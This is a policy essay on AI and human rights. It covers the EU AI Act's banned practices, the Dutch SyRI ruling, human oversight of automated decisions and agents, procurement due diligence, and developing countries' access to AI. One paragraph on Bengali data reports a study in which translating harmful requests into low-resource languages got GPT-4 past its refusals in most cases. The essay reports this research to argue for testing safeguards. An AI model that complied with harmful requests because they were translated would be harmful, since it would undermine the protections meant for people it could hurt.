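Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists eight specific AI practices that have been illegal since 2 February 2025.

| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
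| Social scoring | Only where the resulting treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting in which the data arose |
| Predicting that a particular person will commit a crime | Only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build face recognition databases | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
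| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data remains legal |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, for suspects in listed serious crimes, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack |

Each entry combines a technology with a purpose or setting, so the legislators did not have to decide whether face recognition as such can comply with human rights. Before the police can use live identification, the state must pass a national law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. In urgent cases the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

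The Act bars a company from using software to infer an employee's emotions, but it lets an immigration authority use such software on an asylum seeker, subject to the rules for "high-risk" systems. The asylum seeker gets weaker protection despite having far more to lose from an error. Such use is plausible, because before the Act the EU itself funded iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested automated lie detection on travellers at its borders. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government may be tempted to describe the surveillance of protesters as national security.

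The ban also covers only "live" face recognition, so it does not apply to police who run recorded footage of a demonstration through face recognition the next day, although other rules in the Act do. When Hungary allowed face recognition to be used against people attending banned Pride marches, civil liberties groups argued that the law breached Article 5. Whether it did depended partly on how quickly the police compared the images.

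A list can also become outdated. As adopted, Article 5 did not mention software for making sexual images of people without their consent. EU legislators agreed to add a ban in 2026, after the Grok scandal, by which time such software had already harmed many women and children.

Enforcement has been slow. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules on penalties took effect only in August 2025, six months after the bans, so nobody could impose a fine under the Act when Budapest held its Pride march that June. Many governments also missed the August deadline for appointing enforcement authorities. No fine under Article 5 was publicly known as of early December 2026.

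The lack of fines is weak evidence either way about whether the bans work. Companies may have dropped the banned practices because the possible fines are so large, which would leave few cases to find. It's also possible that few authorities have looked for violations.

### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI (System Risk Indication), a government program for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. No list of prohibited systems had banned it. A municipality and other public bodies would ask the social affairs ministry to examine a neighbourhood. Officials could then link up to 17 categories of data about its residents, including their work, debts, housing, benefits and fines. The software compared the linked records with a risk model and flagged people for further investigation. The authorities did not automatically tell people they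 had been flagged, and could keep a risk report on someone for up to two years.

A group of NGOs and two well-known writers sued the state. Philip Alston, then the Human Rights Council's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief warning about the effect on poor people. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

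The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it could not verify that the benefit to society justified the intrusion, given the safeguards in the law, because the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, supposedly so that fraudsters could not adapt to them. Residents could not check or challenge what SyRI had inferred about them. The state had used the system only in poorer districts, and without more information the court could not rule out that it discriminated against their residents. The court held that a state has a special responsibility when it applies new technologies, and declared the legislation non-binding. The government did not appeal.

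The court ruled only that this particular system, given its legal basis and level of secrecy, did not comply. A government could in principle have proposed a new version with an open model, less data and a duty to inform people. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public and private bodies and analysing it, which critics called "Super SyRI". When a court rules against one system, the state can still introduce another, which opponents then have to challenge in a new case.

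SyRI also shows that the burden of proof can decide a case. The residents would probably have lost if they had needed to prove that the software was biased, since only the state could see the model. They won because the state had to justify the intrusion and would not disclose enough to do so. A workable way to apply the UN's phrase "unless and until" would be to require the body that wants to use a system to show that its safeguards are adequate, and to count secrecy against it.

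### Objections to a general ban clause

A ban on whatever violates human rights is too vague to use directly as a penal rule. Nobody could fairly fine a company for creating an "undue" risk without telling it what that means. Even though Article 5 lists specific prohibitions, the European Commission needed well over 100 pages of guidelines to explain it. Courts have given meaning to many vague words in human rights law, such as "arbitrary" in the Covenant's article on privacy, but they do so case by case over years, and companies need to know the rules before they build something. The vagueness is much less of a problem if states treat the UN's wording as an instruction to write their own lists.

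The clause is redundant for violations that have happened, since a ministry must already stop using an AI system that violates the Covenant. The undue-risk test goes further because it would require a state to act before anyone suffers harm, rather than wait for a victim to find out and sue.

The case of Clearview AI shows why that can matter. This American company collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a face recognition service for police. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They acted under existing privacy law, but by then the company had already built its database, and it disputed that European law applied to it.

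The most serious problem is that the Council has no tribunal to rule that an application is impossible to operate lawfully. National courts and regulators can make that ruling, as the Dutch case shows, but SyRI's opponents had an independent court and a government that obeyed it. In a country where the police are accountable to nobody, the government that runs a surveillance system also decides whether the system respects human rights. The clause will therefore achieve least in such countries, where people most need its protection. It could still give other governments a reason to cite for refusing to sell such a system, though the Assembly's version contains no request that they refuse.

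Finally, a ban may block useful tools. The same technology that identifies protesters can find an abducted child, and regulators who fear blame for approving something harmful have less reason to worry about people left without help by a delay. Banning particular uses avoids much of this problem, as the EU did when it allowed police to use the technology to search for missing people. Moratoriums are riskier because a temporary stop can last for years if nobody has to review it. Setting a review date and stating clearly what evidence would end the moratorium would reduce that risk.

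Türk compared AI with medicine at a UN meeting. According to a United Nations transcript, he said a new drug may need 10 to 15 years of trials and review before it reaches the market, and asked whether the world was taking the same care with AI. The comparison supports testing before release, but it fits a narrow product, such as software that reads X-rays, better than a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, its developer may change it every few months, and a 10-year trial would be impossible for one that becomes obsolete within a year.

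### Türk's "red lines"

In September 2026, Türk called for "red lines" and independent verification, addressing in particular the governments that host AI companies and those involved in their supply chains, Arete News reported. Only a handful of countries are home to the leading developers or make the advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so an agreement among them could have more practical effect than a call to all 193 UN members. Such an agreement would also need the United States, which has withdrawn from the Council's work.

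Red lines are limits that governments fix in advance so that nobody has to weigh the benefits again each time. They overlap with the reported ban clause, but under the clause, as the Assembly worded it, a state asks whether an application can comply with human rights law, and the answer may depend on who uses it and why. Red lines suit dangers that hardly any purpose could justify. They are a poor fit for the hiring program because an employer can correct a biased ranking, and a legislator would struggle to write a simple limit that forbids the bias without forbidding the software.

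Independent testing would partly make up for the lack of anyone to decide whether an application respects human rights. Outside testers could measure how often a face recognition system mistakes one person for another, or whether a chatbot gives women and men different advice, without relying on the supplier's word. But they could not tell from the software alone whether the police had a good reason to scan a particular crowd. A judge or regulator with access to police records would have to decide that, so testing can support a ban on certain uses but cannot replace legal supervision.

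No company is known to have replied publicly to the letter that Türk had said he would send. Microsoft published a code of conduct that September for keeping its AI under human control, according to a headline on La Télé's site, but nothing indicates that it was responding to him. A company can change its own code of conduct at any time, and unless it lets outsiders check, the public has only the company's word that it follows the code.

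## Human oversight, impact assessment and remedy

Any ban that governments are likely to pass would leave most AI systems in use. The Council asks states to consider human rights when they write their own rules for these systems, as Shany notes for the Institute for Ethics in AI. It leaves the content of those rules to each government. Before voting on an AI bill, a parliament could ask whose rights the systems put at risk and whether existing law already protects those people. It could also consult them. Brazil consulted groups that might be affected by its AI bill, as the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights noted in a report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). The Working Group found that lawmakers in many other cases had not meaningfully involved civil society.

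OHCHR's June 2026 study offers legislators more specific ideas. It recommends that states require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use, and keep public registers of the systems their authorities use, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

### What counts as human oversight

Human oversight means that a person can understand, check and overturn an AI system's decisions. Shany quotes only the phrase "meaningful human oversight", from the preamble. Keystone-ATS reports in La Télé that every decision involving AI must be "contrôlée par un être humain". The French verb more often means "checked" than "controlled", and a check can come after the decision.

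A duty to check every decision would be unworkable if governments took it literally. A spam filter makes a decision about each email, and nobody could review them all. The form of oversight has to depend on what is at stake.

A benefits office could organise human oversight in several ways. If a caseworker must approve each refusal before it takes effect, they can catch a mistake before it hurts anyone, but approval is slow and caseworkers can fall into the habit of clicking "confirm". The office could instead let the system decide while a supervisor monitors the results and can halt it. The supervisor might notice that refusals had doubled overnight, but would rarely spot one wrong refusal. Or the office could review decisions only when people complain. A reviewer then has time to study the case closely, but the claimant may lose her flat while she waits, and people who do not know they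 can complain get no review.

An office can combine all three, and probably should for refusals. It cannot simply put a person's name on the system's decision. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Schufa, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

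### Whether people catch the errors

Recent experiments give little reason to trust human approval by itself. In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. Participants also often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

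Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested a situation much like that of the woman whose job application a program ranked low. In their 2025 experiment, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. They were volunteers with no real vacancy to fill, so recruiters might be more careful, but the Joint Research Centre found the same tendency to follow biased advice in professionals.

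Training does not reliably solve the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Half received correct diagnostic advice from a language model, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85 per cent in the first group and about 73 per cent in the second. The trial was small, but its participants had the expertise to recognise the mistakes.

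A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women had a better result. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, AI sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. Results published in 2025 showed that this method found 29 per cent more cancers and cut readings by 44 per cent. The trial measured how well radiologists and AI performed together, not whether the radiologists caught the AI's errors. Still, it supports concentrating human attention where a mistake would matter most.

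"Meaningful" oversight should therefore mean oversight that an authority can test. The caseworker needs time, the original documents and permission to disagree with the system without harming her performance record. Her managers could slip cases with known errors into her workload and count how many she catches. How often she overturns the system's decisions is less informative, since a very low rate could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is really checking.

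The Working Group says some automated decisions are undesirable even with a human involved. It mentions a Philippine bill that would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable. That could help someone who distrusts the AI system in a benefits program, as long as choosing a human does not mean a longer wait.

### Agents that work unattended

Approving each decision is even harder with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by searching files, running software or sending messages without a person directing every step. The Working Group concentrated on "narrow" systems for specific tasks, so its 2025 report offers little guidance on agents. OHCHR's 2026 study goes a little further. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, it calls for due diligence to cover the indirect and cumulative effects of multiple agents.

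People who use agents already tend to stop approving every step. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published figures on how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps to monitoring the work. The figures do not measure how many errors they missed. A programmer can also usually test whether code works, and it is harder to test whether a refusal of benefits was just.

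It would make sense for a benefits office to limit what an AI agent can do. The agent could read files, compare them with official registers and draft a letter, but its access rights would prevent it from stopping a payment or contacting a claimant's employer. A person would have to approve those steps because they may cause irreversible harm. The office would also need a complete log of the agent's actions and a way to stop it partway through a task.

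The final check can still fail. If the agent confuses two people with the same name early on, every later step may be logical, and the caseworker will receive a coherent summary about the wrong person. The caseworker can catch the mistake only by reading the source documents as well as the summary, which an office that bought the agent to save time will be tempted to skip.

### Due diligence when a city buys a system

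The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights describe due diligence as a continuing process in which a company looks for possible harm, tries to prevent it, checks whether its measures work and accounts for the results. They also call for remedies when harm occurs. The Working Group applies the same process to governments when they buy technology. This matters because a claimant can rarely switch to another provider, as a customer might.

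Suppose a city wants to buy a system that ranks housing benefit claims by how likely they are to contain errors, so staff can check the highest-ranked claims first.

The city's first task, before it invites bids, is to identify the possible harm through a human rights impact assessment. Officials would ask claimants, including people with disabilities and migrants, how delays and extra checks affect them. They would then judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. An eviction, for example, is harder to undo than the loss of a month's benefit, which the city can pay back. Officials should also ask whether they need the system at all, or whether a clearer application form would prevent more errors.

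The city can prevent some of this harm through the contract. The Working Group cites Chile, which uses standard tender language to ask suppliers for measures of statistical fairness and analyses of bias. The city could also demand documentation, a right to have outsiders audit the system and an end to the contract if serious bias persists. But it may have little bargaining power. The Working Group notes that only a few large companies develop AI, that buyers can become dependent on one supplier, and that purchasing officials have little time to question a seller's claims. It suggests that businesses jointly press developers for improvements, and cities could do the same.

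Once the system is running, the city has to track its effects on each group, because totals can hide a serious problem. Suppose there are 9,000 error-free claims, 1,000 of them from people with disabilities. The system wrongly flags 200 of these 1,000, or 20 per cent, and 400 of the other 8,000, or 5 per cent. The overall rate of false flags is below 7 per cent, but a disabled claimant is four times as likely as other claimants to face an unjustified check. Staff should also check a random sample of low-ranked claims. If they check only flagged claims, they will find errors only there, and the system will appear more accurate than it is.

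The city must also report what it has found. After the SyRI affair, the Netherlands set up a public register of government algorithms in 2022, and the Working Group lists Estonia, Germany and the United Kingdom among the states that have created similar registers or are doing so. A register entry shows that a system exists, but people also need to know how it performs. In Spain, the delivery company Just Eat went further for its workers in 2021 by signing a collective agreement that created a commission to supervise changes to its algorithms.

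Lastly, the city should put right the harm it has caused. Repaying one claimant isn't enough if the same fault affected hundreds of others, so the city would have to search its records and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain.

Amsterdam tried much of this with Smart Check, a system it built to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. A council of welfare recipients and advocates opposed it from the start. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the system was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It was also little better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it.

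The case is good evidence for tracking, since the live pilot exposed a bias that earlier testing had missed. It is weaker evidence for impact assessment, because the city went ahead over the objections of the people it had consulted. An assessment protects people only if its findings can stop a project, but whoever writes it often works for the body that wants the system. The Working Group observes that under the EU's rules, no clear red lines apply even after such an assessment.

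### What a refused claimant needs

If the city's system ranks a woman's claim as suspicious and a caseworker refuses it, she has to know that AI was involved before she can contest the refusal. The Working Group wants authorities to notify people before using such a system and again when it affects someone's rights.

She also needs a reason she can respond to. Transparency means the city discloses that it uses the system, who supplied it and what data go into it. Explainability means the city can tell her why the system ranked her claim as it did. A risk score of 0.82 would be useless to her, but if the letter said that the rent she declared differed from the rent recorded for her address, she could send her lease to show that the record was out of date.

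The EU's Court of Justice set a similar standard in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the agency had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The agency could meet the standard by showing how different data would have changed the result. If it claimed this would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

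The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that OHCHR likewise wants states to remove excessive trade-secret claims that block access to justice. Even without such claims, a language model can give a plausible reason for its ranking that isn't a reliable record of what produced it. This is a strong argument for using a simpler model for benefits decisions, one whose workings officials can trace.

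An explanation alone will not help her pay her rent. She also needs access to her file, enough time to reply, and a reviewer who did not make the first decision and can reverse it. Ideally the city would keep paying her until the review ends, though it might then struggle to recover money from people who were not entitled to it.

As in the SyRI case, who bears the burden of proof may decide the outcome. The Working Group recommends placing it on the company or authority. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, showed the danger of placing it on individuals. The scheme averaged people's yearly income over fortnights and treated mismatches with their declared earnings as debts. People with irregular work had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing. The method was unlawful, and the government later repaid or cancelled debts worth more than A$1 billion.

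### Voluntary duties and the laws that enforce them

Critics object that due diligence under the Guiding Principles is voluntary for companies unless national law requires it. The Working Group learned from consulting companies that many had only begun to work out how the AI they buy and use could harm people. A case involving Spain's football league shows why enforceable law matters. The data protection authority fined the league over an alleged failure to assess the risks of biometric identification in stadiums. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data, which might have ended the matter under a voluntary standard.

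The Working Group wants states to make due diligence mandatory, according to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells concludes from the Working Group's findings that legislation needs to be "far more decisive".

Some governments have already turned the principles into law. Since 2017 France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious human rights abuses, including by their suppliers. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, and an appeal court upheld the order in 2025. Judges can therefore enforce duties that began as voluntary principles, although ordering a better plan does not necessarily compensate anyone.

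A legal duty can also have loopholes. New York City requires independent bias audits of certain hiring software, which the Working Group recommends as a model for other uses of AI. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company can therefore cite its human recruiters as a reason not to audit the software, even though experiments suggest that recruiters often follow biased advice.

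The EU has narrowed or delayed its main laws on the subject. Its 2024 due diligence directive originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In February 2026 legislators raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, postponed companies' duties until July 2029 and removed the common EU rules on civil liability. The largest American AI developers can still fall under the directive through their sales in Europe. But it mainly covers a company's own operations and its suppliers, and largely leaves out what customers do with a product. A developer could therefore have no duty under the directive to examine how a city's benefits office uses its model.

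The AI Act fits the benefits case much better. It classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and authorities must assign trained staff to oversee them and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. For now, a claimant in an EU city has to rely mainly on data protection law, equality law and her country's ordinary rules for appealing against official decisions.

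## Access to AI and a voice for developing countries

Audits, trained supervisors and public registers cost money that many governments do not have. A country that buys all its AI from abroad also has little say in how developers build it. Bangladesh and its partners wanted the Council to address both problems. In August 2026 Bangladesh's delegate said that international cooperation, capacity-building and "meaningful participation" must be an integral part of the Council's work on AI, according to the United Nations transcript.

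### What the sponsors asked for

According to Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, the preamble calls for capacity development, knowledge-sharing, technology transfer and access to open models, so that developing countries can have "full, equal and meaningful participation" in discussions of AI. Because they are in the preamble, these calls don't require any particular government to act. The operative paragraphs add that states' measures on AI should promote the participation of other states. La Télé puts this more firmly, reporting that all countries must be able to take part in discussions on regulating AI. The outlet expects regulation to come up at the world AI summit planned for Geneva in June 2027, the same month as the Council's debate.

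In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them and 118 countries belonged to none. Inviting more governments will not be enough if they cannot afford to send specialists or cannot follow the discussion. Awa Dabo, the Deputy High Commissioner, told the August meeting that OHCHR had moved some of its consultations online to save money. She said these online meetings often use only one language, which limits who can take part.

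"Capacity-building" can mean anything from teaching a regulator how to audit a benefits system to paying for a data centre. OHCHR would struggle to provide even the cheaper kind. Dabo said hiring restrictions had kept it from filling new field posts that the Council had asked for, which were to cover economic and social rights and the right to development.

Open models look like a cheaper way to get access to AI. A university in Nepal can download an open-weight model, adapt it to local needs and run it without paying a foreign company for each use. In the Global Digital Compact, governments counted open AI models as digital public goods, provided they comply with the law and "do no harm", but a general-purpose model that anyone can download can hardly meet that condition.

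The university also needs hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If one AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the university needs at least 13 chips just to load the model. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips cost about $390,000, before electricity and staff. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop but are less capable. This is why it matters that the call to defend digital public goods, as La Télé reports it, specifically mentions access to digital infrastructure.

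Bangladesh has an interest in the passage on languages. Bengali has more than 230 million native speakers but accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. English accounts for more than 40 per cent. Scarce data can make a model less safe as well as less useful. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79 per cent of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with about 1 per cent in English. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, but the experiment is a good reason for companies to test safeguards in every language they offer.

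### How concentrated AI is

Velez stresses the Council's insistence that technical capacity should not be concentrated among a few actors, but to a large extent it already is. The figures below, all published in 2025, come from Stanford University's AI Index, the research group Epoch AI, a team at Oxford University, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

| Measure | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
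| Notable AI models released in 2024 | United States 40, China 15, Europe 3 | Stanford |
| Private investment in AI in 2024 | United States $109 billion, China $9 billion | Stanford |
| Computing power of known AI supercomputers | United States 75 per cent, China 15 per cent | Epoch AI |
| Countries with data centres specialised in AI | 32 | Oxford |
| Corporate research spending in all fields | 100 companies account for 40 per cent | UNCTAD |

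Some of these figures probably understate China's position. The private investment figures exclude state funding, and Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. But no plausible correction would give Africa, South Asia or Latin America a large share of the total.

AI use is spreading more evenly than AI ownership. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with about 14 per cent in the Global South. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel still saw a danger in the gap.

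People who use a service they don't control can lose access to it. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. Governments can also restrict supply. In January 2025 the United States announced a rule that would have capped most countries' purchases of advanced AI chips, but the next administration dropped it before it took effect.

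Volker Türk has treated concentrated control of AI as a human rights problem in rich countries too. In September he told the Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On this view, moving some data centres to poorer countries would help only if it also made AI companies more accountable.

### Protection from harm and a claim to benefits

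The Council claims both that people have rights against harm from AI and that people, or whole countries, are entitled to share in its benefits. These claims need different legal arguments.

Suppose a woman has early lung cancer. If her hospital's software misses it because the developer tested the software only on Europeans, she may have a discrimination claim, and it is fairly clear whom to hold responsible. If her district has neither the software nor a radiologist, she may die of the same cancer, but no one has misused AI against her. Her government may be unable to afford the software, the company may not sell it there, and foreign governments will probably deny that they owe her anything.

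Shany argues in a 2025 white paper that more productive and accurate AI could raise living standards and strengthen the protection of rights in areas such as health, education and safety at work. These benefits can be large, but their size alone does not make them a legal entitlement.

The right to science is the best legal basis for such an entitlement. Article 15 of the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which binds more than 170 states, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Each state must work towards the Covenant's rights to the maximum of its available resources, partly through international assistance and cooperation. In 2020 the Covenant's expert committee said that developed states should help build up science and technology in developing countries.

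The woman could invoke this right mainly against her own government, for example if it bought the software for the capital and ignored her district. The Covenant does not state how much one country must give another. Companies might cite Article 15's protection of authors' interests in their scientific work as a reason not to share a model, but the committee has held since 2005 that this protects human authors and not corporations. A bigger obstacle is that the Covenant does not bind the United States, home to most of the leading developers.

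The right to development concerns inequality between countries more directly. The General Assembly proclaimed it in a non-binding 1986 declaration, which entitles every person and all peoples to take part in, contribute to and enjoy development. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes a right to development binding for its parties, but the main AI powers are not among them. At the August 2026 meeting, Uganda called for states to finalise a binding covenant on the right to development. It was speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

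The United States cast the only vote against the 1986 declaration on the right to development, and eight countries abstained, including Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany. American diplomats have since argued that the right has no agreed meaning and that governments could claim it for themselves, whereas human rights belong to individuals. European governments have generally accepted the right but resisted a treaty on it, arguing that each state is primarily responsible for its own development. The United States has also long insisted that technology transfer be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, because private companies own most of the technology. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's resolution on using AI to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, but in March 2025 it told the Assembly that it "rejects and denounces" those goals.

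Some lawyers base the case for equal access to technology on solidarity between countries. Bailliet, the UN's independent expert on international solidarity, argues in *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity*, a report to the General Assembly, that solidarity can clarify the duties of states, companies and civil society to strengthen that access. This is a good moral argument, but a weaker legal one than Article 15. Trade law is more specific. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires developed members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, though members can choose which incentives to offer.

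These texts help Bangladesh argue that access to AI is more than charity, and they give people there grounds to ask what their government does with the technology it obtains. None of them gives the country an enforceable right to a particular model or chip.

### Development and the scrutiny of governments

The core group presents development and human rights protection as compatible. Bangladesh's mission described the resolution's approach as centred on human rights, according to bdnews24.com. Egypt told the August meeting that AI could contribute to sustainable development but must be developed and used in line with existing human rights law. Khan, Bangladesh's ambassador in New York, urged governments to use new technologies for sustainable development instead of letting them fuel hatred and violence, The Bangladesh Today reported.

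China puts development first. On 2 July 2026 its ambassador in Geneva delivered a joint statement to the Council for 65 countries on using AI to improve accessibility. Xinhua's *China delivers joint statement on AI accessibility at UN* (2026) lists four proposals: a "development-oriented approach"; AI that is people-centred and serves everyone; equal accessibility for different groups and for all countries; and wider sharing of benefits, including by closing the digital divide. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Venezuela were among the countries that joined the statement. These aims are reasonable, and better accessibility would bring real benefits, such as allowing a blind person to use a public website for the first time. But Xinhua's summary does not mention surveillance, independent oversight or remedies against a government.

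China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and it launched a year later with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Fewer than half as many countries signed up as backed the Geneva statement, perhaps because joining an organization commits a government to more than endorsing a text does. The United States also offers access, but through trade. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a program to export packages of American chips, models and software. A country that accepts either offer may get useful technology but still depend on a foreign supplier.

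CIVICUS Lens objects that China's state-led approach leaves no role for civil society, while its emphasis on development helps China present itself as a leader of the Global South. Velez, writing about the Council's work in general, rejects attempts by China, Russia, Cuba and Eritrea to offer technical cooperation as a substitute for scrutiny and accountability. Velez writes that some states have taken this approach to Yemen, although domestic institutions there have no clear prospect of delivering justice. A government could likewise accept AI training and equipment while refusing to answer questions about how its police use them.

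In a statement published by Derechos Digitales, NGOs had raised a milder version of this concern about the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024. According to the South Centre (2024), a think tank of developing countries, that resolution did recognise that AI without adequate safeguards could lead to discrimination, undercut human rights and hold back sustainable development. The NGOs objected mainly to the resolution's emphasis, which can influence what projects governments fund.

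It would be unfair to equate Resolution 63/15 with China's approach, since its core group included Austria and Greece and the Council called for due diligence, human oversight and remedies. But the two have some of the same supporters. Egypt belonged to the core group and, Xinhua reported, also spoke in support of China's accessibility resolution in October. A government can want Chinese technology without sharing China's view of human rights, and critics who treat every mention of development as a cover for repression are likely to alienate governments whose support they need.

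The fear still has a factual basis. In 2020, after deadly protests over the arrest of an opposition candidate, Ugandan police said they had traced suspects using a camera network supplied by the Chinese company Huawei. The network added to Uganda's technical capacity but also gave some of its citizens more reason to fear joining a protest. Western companies have sold surveillance technology to repressive governments too.

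States have already rejected the argument that development should come before other rights. At the 1993 Vienna conference on human rights, 171 states agreed by consensus that a lack of development does not justify restricting internationally recognised rights. The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development makes the human person the central subject of development.

Donors and lenders could apply this principle to AI by requiring an impact assessment before paying for a system, and by funding the regulator or court that will supervise it as well as the ministry that will run it. Some recipients would call these conditions interference, especially if the donor does not impose them on its own police. They would object less if the same conditions applied to every country that buys or sells the technology.

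## Whether the resolution leads towards binding law

The Council's standards could spread through conditions on aid without any change in the law. The title of Shany's commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, raises the question of whether they could also become law. Resolution 63/15 is soft law, meaning that it sets out standards without legally binding states to follow them. Shany reads it as a sign that states and international organisations are increasingly interested in specifying human rights standards for AI. This reading does not imply that they have created any law.

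Shany had given a fuller answer in November 2025, when he proposed an international AI bill of human rights. He held four consultations with experts, who broadly agreed that states were unlikely to conclude a global treaty and would probably dilute one heavily if they did. He therefore recommended starting with soft law, which a regional or global organisation, a professional association or even a university could adopt fairly quickly. States could agree later on who should enforce it. His main precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which followed private drafts, including one from 1940 that the novelist H. G. Wells helped to write. The Declaration became the basis of the two Covenants of 1966. This precedent is encouraging, but the Covenants took effect only in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration.

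Shany's bill would contain seven rights: access to AI, privacy protection, freedom from algorithmic bias, transparency and explanations, freedom from manipulation, a human decision and human contact, and accountability for harm. Resolution 63/15 addresses much of the same subject matter less precisely. For example, the Council mentions "meaningful human oversight", which a benefits office could satisfy with a supervisor whom the claimant never meets. Under Shany's proposal, people could generally opt out of automated decisions on matters such as welfare, immigration, jobs and credit, or challenge them before a human. The right would not cover trivial matters such as the order of posts in a social media feed. In criminal cases, a court could not rely on an algorithm alone, even with the defendant's consent.

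The resolution could still contribute to binding law in four ways. Courts and committees could interpret existing treaties as covering AI, states could develop customary law, parliaments could copy the Council's standards into national law, or governments could negotiate a new treaty. National laws and new interpretations of existing treaties are the most likely to have some effect in the next few years.

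### Existing treaties

One argument for relying on existing treaties is that their broad wording can cover technology the drafters never saw. In 1988 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, held that the right to privacy requires states to regulate personal information kept on computers, including information held by private companies. In 2020 the committee that monitors the convention on racial discrimination issued guidance on algorithmic profiling by police. The United States and China have both joined that convention, but the United States has not ratified the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and China has not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

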